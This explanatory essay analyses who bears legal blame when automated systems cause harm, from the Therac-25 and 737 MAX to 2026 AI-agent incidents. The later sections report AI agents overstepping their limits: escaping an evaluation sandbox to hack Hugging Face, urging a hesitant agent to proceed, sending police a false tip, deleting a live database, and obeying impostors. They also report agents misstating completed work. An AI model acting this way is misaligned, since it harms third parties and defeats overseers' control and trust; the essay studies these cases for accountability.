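In the first Tyler accident, the operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed "B" to turn on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a radiation reading that was far too low. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

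The operator's keystrokes were the last human decisions before the harm, and they were reasonable. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and at another clinic it showed as many as 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that she had been trained to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

The fault depended on how fast the operator typed. After she entered a treatment, the software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register corrections. If she changed X-rays to electrons within those eight seconds, the screen showed the new setting and the turntable moved to match it, but the beam kept its X-ray strength. A beginner would probably have been too slow to cause the accident. After the second overdose at Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce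 the fault. AECL's engineers reproduced it only after Hager told them to type faster.

A different fault caused the last accident at Yakima. During setup, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at one of those moments.

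Leveson and Turner think the decision to rely on software for safety mattered more than either bug. The first bug was also in the Therac-20, where a physicist in Chicago found it after noticing that new students, who corrected their entries in unusual ways, kept blowing the machine's fuses. It harmed no patients there because the Therac-20's hardware prevented the beam from turning on. Whoever decided to leave this protection out of the Therac-25 therefore had far more control over the deaths than the operator, or even the programmer.

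AECL repeatedly denied that the Therac-25 could be at fault. When the physicist at Marietta asked whether the machine could deliver an unspread beam, the company's engineers said this was impossible. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a small switch, although it could not make the switch fail, and announced that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 it told Yakima that the machine could not have caused the first patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. According to Hager, AECL staff gave Tyler the same assurance a few weeks later. By then the company knew about Hamilton, and the Marietta patient had been suing it for months. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure, and had left out programming errors.

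The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and required AECL to draw up a plan to correct it. Hospitals kept using the machine until after the sixth overdose. In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. The final repairs restored independent hardware protection.

Several victims or their families sued, and the cases settled out of court. The Marietta patient's lawyer told Rose (*Fatal Dose*, 1994) that AECL had settled once he gave notice that he would question its staff under oath. Neither Rose nor Leveson and Turner could find out who the programmer was. There was never an official investigation of the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, and nobody appears to have faced criminal charges. AECL disputed parts of Leveson and Turner's account but would not specify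 which. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, though much of the evidence against the company comes from its own letters.

The Therac-25 does not fit Elish's pattern. The operators had almost no control over the overdoses, but the official response did not single them out for blame. The company, which did have control, paid at least some of the victims but never had to explain publicly who had removed the locks or why. The operators may have been lucky that a physicist could prove what the machine had done. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that hospitals have had similar radiation accidents since, and that operators have been blamed for some that resulted from bad design.

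### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in certain manoeuvres. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up.

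This happened to a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The Fifth Circuit (2026), an American appeals court, gives the death tolls as 189 and 157, a total of 346. Nobody ordered either aircraft to dive. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before the crash. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the tail motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they were flying too fast to move the surface by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Both crews were trying to stop a failure that began with Boeing's decisions years earlier to let MCAS depend on one sensor and to leave it out of the pilots' manuals.

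At first, the pilots seemed likely to take much of the blame. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that they had not completely followed the procedures, and a US congressman argued that pilots with American training would have coped. The inquiries were more critical of Boeing. Indonesian investigators mentioned the crew's mistakes but also faulted the single sensor, the missing information, a badly calibrated part and the airline's maintenance. A US House committee blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, as well as the regulator that had approved the aircraft.

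In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the MCAS software. The deception had kept MCAS out of the manuals and pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. About 70% of this went to the airlines that had bought the aircraft, $500 million went to the victims' families, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

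Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, who had been the chief technical pilot for the MAX and had dealt with the FAA over training. They accused him of fraud, alleging that he had misled the agency. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about an important change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. No one was tried for designing or approving a system that could crash an aircraft when one sensor failed.

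The case against the company lasted longer. Justice Department records show that Boeing pleaded not guilty in January 2023, two years after admitting the facts. In 2024 the department accused Boeing of breaching the 2021 agreement, according to Air Data News. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. Under a new administration, the department asked him to dismiss the charge, and he did so in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

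O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with the government. He sharply criticised the government's argument that it might lose at trial. According to The Texas Lawbook, he pointed out that prosecutors already had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected an appeal by the victims' families. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes the judges as saying that federal law gives victims no "unlimited right" to appeal when prosecutors drop a case.

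Even a conviction would have been for deceiving a regulator, not for killing anyone. Lying to officials is often easier to prove than criminal carelessness in a design. Similarly, after a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, Cruise paid a criminal fine for leaving the dragging out of a report to the safety regulator. A company that designs a dangerous machine and describes it honestly might face no criminal charge.

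In the civil courts, Boeing accepted in 2021 that it was liable to compensate the families of those who died in Ethiopia. The case began as a good example of Elish's pattern but ended up outside it, because Boeing had most control over MCAS and has paid most of the money. Any families who wanted to see a guilty person punished, as Danaher thinks people in their position usually do, were disappointed. Identifiable people had made the decisions about the sensor and the manuals, but prosecutors did not convict any of them, so the lack of punishment was not due to the machine acting beyond anyone's control.

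### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental self-driving system was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. The car had been in self-driving mode for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

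The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before settling on "bicycle". With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

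With 1.2 seconds left before the impact, the software detected that Herzberg was directly in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed a delay, called "action suppression", to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but it gave the driver no warning. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, as the car began to slow down gently. Vasquez turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

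Even without the delay, the software might not have braked hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that could prevent a crash. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with that braking switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and struck her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

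There was no human trigger, since Vasquez's last deliberate act towards the car was to put it in self-driving mode. Her failure came afterwards, when she was supposed to be watching the road with her hands near the wheel but was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. Her lawyers maintained that she had only been listening to the show and was reading work messages. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

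The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of drivers, and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely looked at the recordings from the camera trained on the driver. The investigators also criticised Arizona's lax oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg was crossing illegally and had drugs in her system that could have impaired her judgment.

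This ranking is open to question, since many of the "contributing" failures explain why the car's last safeguard was one distracted person. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them rather than to assign fault, and US law bars its reports from evidence in damages suits. But a reader who sees only the official cause could easily conclude that the driver was at fault.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat would not have protected her, because it covers only cars that the government has authorised to drive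 themselves, and hers was a prototype that still needed supervision.

Of the four cases, this is the closest to a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had no say in the delay, the disabled braking or the number of people in the car, yet she was the only one prosecutors charged. The case differs slightly from what Elish describes because Vasquez could have looked up. She deserved some blame for watching television while the two-tonne test vehicle travelled at 44 miles per hour, whoever designed it. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, had the means to check whether she was doing it, and was not prosecuted. The NTSB described her distraction as typical of people who supervise automation, so Uber should have expected it.

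### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car.

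McGee's decision to reach for the phone was the last one before the crash. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Drivers using Autopilot had to keep watching the road, and he admitted that he hadn't. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

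In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the losses of Angulo and the Benavides family at $129 million. Tesla owed its share, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of roughly $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. Tesla has to pay nearly all the money the court awarded, despite its smaller share of the fault, because the punitive damages apply to it alone.

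Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Electrek also reports that she had earlier sanctioned Tesla for "willful" misconduct in the litigation. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending there.

Business groups filed arguments on Tesla's side in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The driver's greater responsibility is a weak reason by itself, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly even when someone else behaves worse. The award is also not obviously out of proportion. It is less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, whereas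 the US Supreme Court's warning in *State Farm* concerned awards of ten times or more. Tesla's supporters have a better case if they can show that its conduct was merely careless.

The Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The concern is serious because a jury that knows how a crash happened can easily think of a feature that would have prevented it. But common practice has never been a complete defence in American law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand and his colleagues held tugboat owners liable for not carrying reliable radios, which few tugs then had, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to take sensible precautions.

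McGee had a good deal of control over the car right up to the crash and was plainly careless, so he was not a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. But the verdict shows that a company can be held liable even when the operator is at fault. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber had not committed a crime. The jury in McGee's case was hearing a civil suit, so it could divide the fault between him and Tesla, and it needed less proof to find against either.

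### How people divide the blame

Prosecutors and jurors bring ordinary intuitions about machines to cases like these, and psychologists have tested some of those intuitions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver drove the car, and a secondary driver could step in. The experimenters varied whether each driver was a human or a machine, and which of them made a mistake.

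In some cases only one driver was at fault, for example when the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver intervened and caused the crash. Participants then blamed the driver at fault more, whether it was a person or a machine. In other cases both drivers were at fault, because the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. When one of them was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. The Uber crash, one of Awad and colleagues' examples, was the second kind of case.

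The second result matters because companies often design cars that rely on a person to correct the software's mistakes. In those cars, nearly every crash the software causes will also involve a mistake by that person. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, drew this conclusion in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* and warned that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve carmakers, and that governments might need to regulate the cars' safety directly.

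PAVE's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises a 2022 experiment on cars that do part of the driving. Participants recognised that the automation had made drivers less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed the drivers most. The experiment is better evidence for Elish's idea than any of the four cases, because it separates the blame people assign from the control they think the driver had.

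Participants in both experiments judged short descriptions, whereas the Miami jurors heard weeks of evidence about what Tesla knew and how it had promoted Autopilot. The jurors did assign most of the fault to the driver, McGee, which is consistent with the experiments. But that could be because McGee was more careless, and nobody knows how they would have divided the fault if a human chauffeur had been in Autopilot's place. The experiments are more worrying for cases that end before trial, because a police officer or an insurance adjuster who sees a distracted driver may never ask what the software was doing.

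### The four cases compared

| Case | Last human decision before the harm | What investigators or jurors found | Criminal cases | Who paid | A moral crumple zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Operators pressed keys to start or resume treatment | Unsafe software and too little hardware protection | None known | Settlements out of court; AECL settled with the Marietta patient | No: operators had little control but took little of the blame |
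| 737 MAX | Pilots tried to stop the dive | One sensor, missing information, weak regulation and some crew errors | Jury acquitted Forkner; judge dismissed the charge against Boeing | Mostly Boeing | At first, but not in the end |
| Uber test car | Vasquez started self-driving mode, then failed to watch the road | Driver's distraction, with Uber's poor safety practices contributing | Vasquez pleaded guilty; no charge against Uber | Uber, in a settlement | Largely, though she could have prevented the crash |
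| Benavides v. Tesla | McGee reached for his phone with his foot on the accelerator | Driver 67% at fault, Tesla 33% | None against Tesla | McGee settled; Tesla owes about $243 million, pending appeal | No: the driver had real control and Tesla shares the blame |

In all four cases, the company that built or ran the machine has paid or may yet pay, but the only person convicted was the one sitting in the machine. This pattern may not hold generally, because people remember these cases for their thorough investigations, which tend to uncover the decisions of engineers and managers. Most accidents are not investigated as thoroughly. Leveson and Turner cite a government study which found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Operators may well take the blame more often in lesser-known accidents.

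Famous cases can also make operators seem more harshly treated than they usually are, because writers like Elish look for cases in which the blame seems unfair. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army board recommended reprimanding one officer for doing roughly what the Army had trained him to do. That case would make operators look worse treated than the Therac-25 case does. The choice of case matters even for a single company. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in lawsuits over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. That same year, a California driver received probation for vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and killed two people.

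Nobody outside the settlement negotiations knows how much Uber paid Herzberg's family or how AECL and the hospitals divided their costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies paid anything close to the full cost of the harm. The cases all come from North American courts and regulators, even though both Boeing crashes happened elsewhere.

These cases do not test Matthias's claim that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. The Therac-25 and MCAS followed fixed instructions. The Uber car's software had trouble recognising Herzberg, but engineers had deliberately programmed it to discard her earlier positions and to wait a second before braking. In each case, investigators or jurors found something a more careful company would have done differently. These are what Oimann calls easy cases, in which somebody was careless. Even so, convicting one safety driver took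 more than five years, and Boeing's prosecution ended after almost five years without a conviction.

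## Whether existing law covers AI agents that act uninstructed

In 2026, several AI agents did damage that no programmer or user had told them to do. The companies involved soon disclosed much of what had happened, but lawyers still disagree about whether anyone broke the law.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. Each of the 898 exercises required a model to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters that block such activity in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. It had also tried to keep them off the internet, but they reached it anyway and searched other companies' systems for the answers. The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models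 and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answers, but they had found a published description of the test that suggested the grader would also check how they had reached those answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

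OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though it should not have been able to do either. On 5 July, after agents had brought down an internal service, security staff closed several gaps, but the leaders of that response did not know the extent of the problem found in May. The tests then resumed, and within a week agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

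Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that the victims were other organisations. By early October, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had sent police a false tip during testing. A false tip wastes police time and may put an innocent person under suspicion, but it doesn't involve breaking into anything.

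In April, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a commercial product, running on Anthropic's Claude. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when it ran into an access problem. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold both the database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had deliberately relaxed a safeguard, but the agent had found an access key that could do far more than Crane realised, and the hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. Rental businesses were without their recent bookings until Railway recovered the data.

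### Agents that obey strangers

Sometimes an agent follows instructions from someone who had no right to give them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave a group of agents long-term memory, email accounts, access to a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases.

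The agents often did what strangers asked if the request did not look harmful. One refused to give a stranger a social security number from its owner's email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for it. In another case, a researcher changed their display name to the owner's. The agent noticed the trick in an existing conversation, but in a new private channel it accepted the impostor as its owner and deleted its own files on request.

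Existing law can deal with the impostor, because a person who tricks an agent into wiping somebody's files intends the damage. Another case is harder because nobody wanted the agent to lose its email. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it disabled its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server.

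Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and reported individual cases, so their study does not establish how often agents obey the wrong person. But a company that gives an agent access to its email can no longer claim that nobody could have expected the agent to do so.

### Intent in hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Its damage offences also require intent, either to access the computer or to cause the damage. The case would be straightforward if an employee of a rival company had done by hand what the agents did to Hugging Face. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended any agent to enter Hugging Face's systems, and no court has treated a program's processing as a guilty mind.

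The agents produced text as they worked through the problem, and OpenAI published extracts. In one, an agent noted that the group was attacking an outside company and that "This is arguably unauthorized", then carried on because it still needed a solution. If a person had written that, a prosecutor would use it as proof that the person knew the attack was unauthorized. It does not show that any OpenAI employee knew, since staff did not discover the attack until days later.

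The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He meant it to spread slowly and unnoticed, but he misjudged the rate, and it crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but not the damage. So a person can be guilty of hacking even if a program selects the victims after its release. But OpenAI's case differs because it had built a test environment to contain its agents, while Morris had written his program to enter computers he had no right to use.

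A prosecutor could also look for the guilty mind in the company as a whole. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so the bank could not escape liability on the ground that no single employee knew everything. The same approach would combine what OpenAI's team saw in May with what its security staff learned in July. The company would then be treated as knowing that its agents had reached the internet without permission and had attacked its own internal services. Knowing of that danger is closer to recklessness than to an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers, and courts have been more reluctant to combine several employees' knowledge to find an intention that none of them had.

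Other crimes raise the same difficulty. Laws against false police reports typically apply only to someone who knew the report was false. If no employee knew about Anthropic's false tip when the models sent it, no employee committed that offence.

Victims of hacking can also sue under the federal statute, but they have to show a violation of its criminal provisions, so they face the same problem of intent. The statute also excludes claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, presumably because Congress did not want customers to sue under a hacking law over buggy programs. Hugging Face therefore cannot use this statute for its most natural complaint, that OpenAI had been careless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate subcommittee in September that Congress let people sue developers and deployers under the statute when an agent commits a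 cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

### What negligence can cover

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI developers, warns that an agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody liable. He may well be right about the hacking statute, but his claim is too broad for liability in general, because an injured person can sue for negligence without proving intent.

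If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI could argue that a test of hacking ability needs models that don't refuse to hack, and that it had isolated them in a way it believed was sound. That argument would have been good in early May but was weaker by July, because agents had already got out and OpenAI had restarted the tests without understanding how. It is generally enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable, as in the Edinburgh case of the boy and the paraffin lamp, so Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted this particular attack. A break-in is the most obvious risk when unfiltered models are trying to break into software. In California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents had acted autonomously.

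The type of harm could be a bigger obstacle, because American courts usually do not let people recover for a stranger's carelessness if they lost only money, with no injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's highest court ruled against them on this ground in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Hugging Face's staff had to investigate the attack and secure their systems again, which cost money, but the attack caused no physical damage. A judge might treat tampering with a server as property damage, but the law on this is unsettled.

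PocketOS would face this obstacle too, and its contracts would be another. A company that pays for a coding tool and hosting usually accepts terms that limit what it can claim if something goes wrong. PocketOS's own customers, the rental businesses, had a contract with PocketOS, so their simplest claim over the lost database would be against PocketOS.

Weil's warning applies most strongly when everyone has been careful. A developer's test environment might pass every outside inspection, and its agents might never show any sign of leaving it. If the agents then escaped and shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would probably lose a negligence claim, however badly they were hurt. Congress could close that gap by imposing liability whether or not anyone was careless, as the draft CLAIM Act would. The July incident at OpenAI was an easier case for negligence law because the company had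 seen agents escape before.

### Tools and people

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects that calling AI agents "rogue" treats tools as people. His view is attractive because nobody says that a lorry with failed brakes has gone rogue. People ask who built it, who serviced it and who sent it out, and courts and legislators have had a long time to work out the answers. Companies that describe their software as a runaway employee may persuade the public that the software is the wrongdoer and the company its first victim.

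For each incident, it helps to separate what the agent was told to do from what it could access. PocketOS fits Ferguson's view well. The agent was given a routine job and, according to Crane, told not to take destructive steps unasked. Yet it had access to a key that could delete the live database. The instruction did not protect the data, but a key with narrower permissions would have, whatever the agent did. People made all the important decisions. Somebody created the key and left it where the agent could find it, somebody at Railway decided how much such keys could do, and somebody stored the backups in the same place as the database.

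In *Agents of Chaos*, too, strangers gave instructions to agents whose access came from their owners. Any company that connects an agent to its email similarly decides to grant access, and can limit what the agent can send.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to describe in these terms. OpenAI told the models to attack particular programs in a test and gave them no access to anyone else's systems, but the models obtained that access themselves. Ordinary tools don't do this, and OpenAI described the incident as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Still, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions against confusing what the models did with what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI also had more to do with the agents' behaviour than the word "rogue" implies. Its own review found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computers had become more common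 during training, and that the training had reinforced them. The exercises made things worse, because no model had ever solved 198 of them, and the agents' messages were overwhelmingly about those.

We can accept that OpenAI had lost control of its agents without thinking of them as people. A farmer who burns stubble on a dry, windy day may lose control of the fire and burn down a neighbour's barn. The neighbour can sue him for carelessness, but he could not be convicted of arson, because he never meant to burn the barn. Similarly, if an agent is only a tool, as Ferguson holds, then only human intentions count under the hacking law, and no human appears to have had the necessary intention in the incidents of 2026.

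Treating agents as people would make it easier to sue the companies that use them, because an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. American courts have not extended this rule to software, and a company that insists its agents are tools is in effect arguing that they shouldn't. Ferguson is right that humans should answer for what agents do, but that doesn't mean existing law always makes them do so.

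Ohm suggested to senators that the FTC could act against AI companies under its ban on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A practice can be unfair even if nobody intended harm, as long as it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this rule against the hotel company Wyndham, whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' payment details. The FTC could argue by analogy that it is unfair to run hacking tests in an environment that has already leaked. But the FTC has limited power to make a first offender pay, so such a case would be more likely to change OpenAI's practices than to compensate anyone.

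### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley also regards agents as products, but he wants a new law. He told the subcommittee that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He and Senator Chris Murphy propose an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking statute so that operators and developers could face criminal penalties and lawsuits.

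The bill would set different tests for operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. An operator would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases.

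It makes sense to expect more of developers. They can test a model before anyone else uses it and restrict what it will do, while a shop that rents an agent to reorder stock may not know that it can hack. But accounts of the bill's wording differ, and the difference matters a good deal. Roll Call describes the two tests as reckless design and reckless deployment. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, whereas a "should have known" standard also covers a developer who never thought about it, so it is closer to ordinary carelessness.

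Under the legal test for developers, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its models could hack, because it was running an evaluation to measure how well they did it. The same will soon be true of any company that trains a leading model. Cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a court would look at much the same evidence as in a negligence claim. OpenAI was also the operator, but the legal test for operators would be harder for a prosecutor to meet, because it requires proof that someone at the company knew the agents would do damage outside the evaluation.

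Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. American law already imprisons people for carelessness in some fields. Edward Hanousek supervised a railway project in Alaska where a worker's digger hit an oil pipeline and polluted a river while Hanousek was off duty at home. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil because he had failed to make sure the pipeline was properly protected, and an appeals court upheld his six-month prison sentence in 1999. He is a fair example of the defendant the senators have in mind, a manager who was in charge of the precautions but did not order the harmful act and was not there when it happened.

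If state attorneys general can also bring cases, a federal decision to drop a charge will not end the matter. The charge against Boeing ended when the Justice Department decided to drop it, and the judge felt unable to prevent that.

The bill covers only hacking, so it would not have applied to PocketOS, whose agent damaged the company's own system, or to the false tip to the police. It is also unclear what would count as reasonable safeguards for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove the developer's restrictions. The developer might have to show that it had limited the model's hacking ability before release, or else not release it.

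Reports from the start of October conflict on whether the senators had introduced the bill. LaCasse writes that they had announced plans to introduce it, whereas Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they had already done so. The bill has not become law and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January.

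### Tracing an act to a person

Under any of these rules, a court has to connect a particular harmful act to something a person did or failed to do. The court would need several kinds of records to make that connection for an AI agent.

| Record | What a court could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, including standing ones | Whether anyone asked for the act, or forbade it |
| The access the agent had, and who granted it | Whether a person supplied the means or the agent obtained them itself |
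| Every action, with the time, the copy of the agent and the version of the model | Which agent did the damage, and when |
| Messages between agents | Whether one agent passed a goal or a method to another |
| The text the agent produced while working | What it was pursuing, and whether a monitor could have noticed |
| Safety settings and changes to them | Who switched off a safeguard, and why |
| Alerts, and what staff wrote about them | What people knew, and when they could have stopped it |

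The last two rows matter most for blame because they concern people. A company may also be least willing to hand over those records.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much work this could be. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack. Dubach counts some 17,600 recovered actions over about four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. No single agent planned the whole attack. One found a way in and told the others, and different agents then used it for different purposes.

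In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused on the grounds that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. If the first agent proceeded, the last instruction it received before acting came from another piece of software. A court would have to trace the instructions back through both agents to the people who set up the test, which would be possible only if someone had kept the messages.

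Some of the agents' messages no longer exist because OpenAI's staff wiped the message board when they rebuilt the damaged internal service in early July. OpenAI describes this as a side effect of the rebuild, and there is no reason to doubt it. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but generally only if it already had reason to expect a lawsuit, and nobody had yet broken into Hugging Face when the messages were wiped.

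The text that agents produce is useful evidence, but a court shouldn't assume it is accurate. Agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that capable agents might in future conceal their goals to avoid detection. He still wants developers to keep agents' text readable to people. A log of what the computer did is harder to dispute, and having both records is better than having only one.

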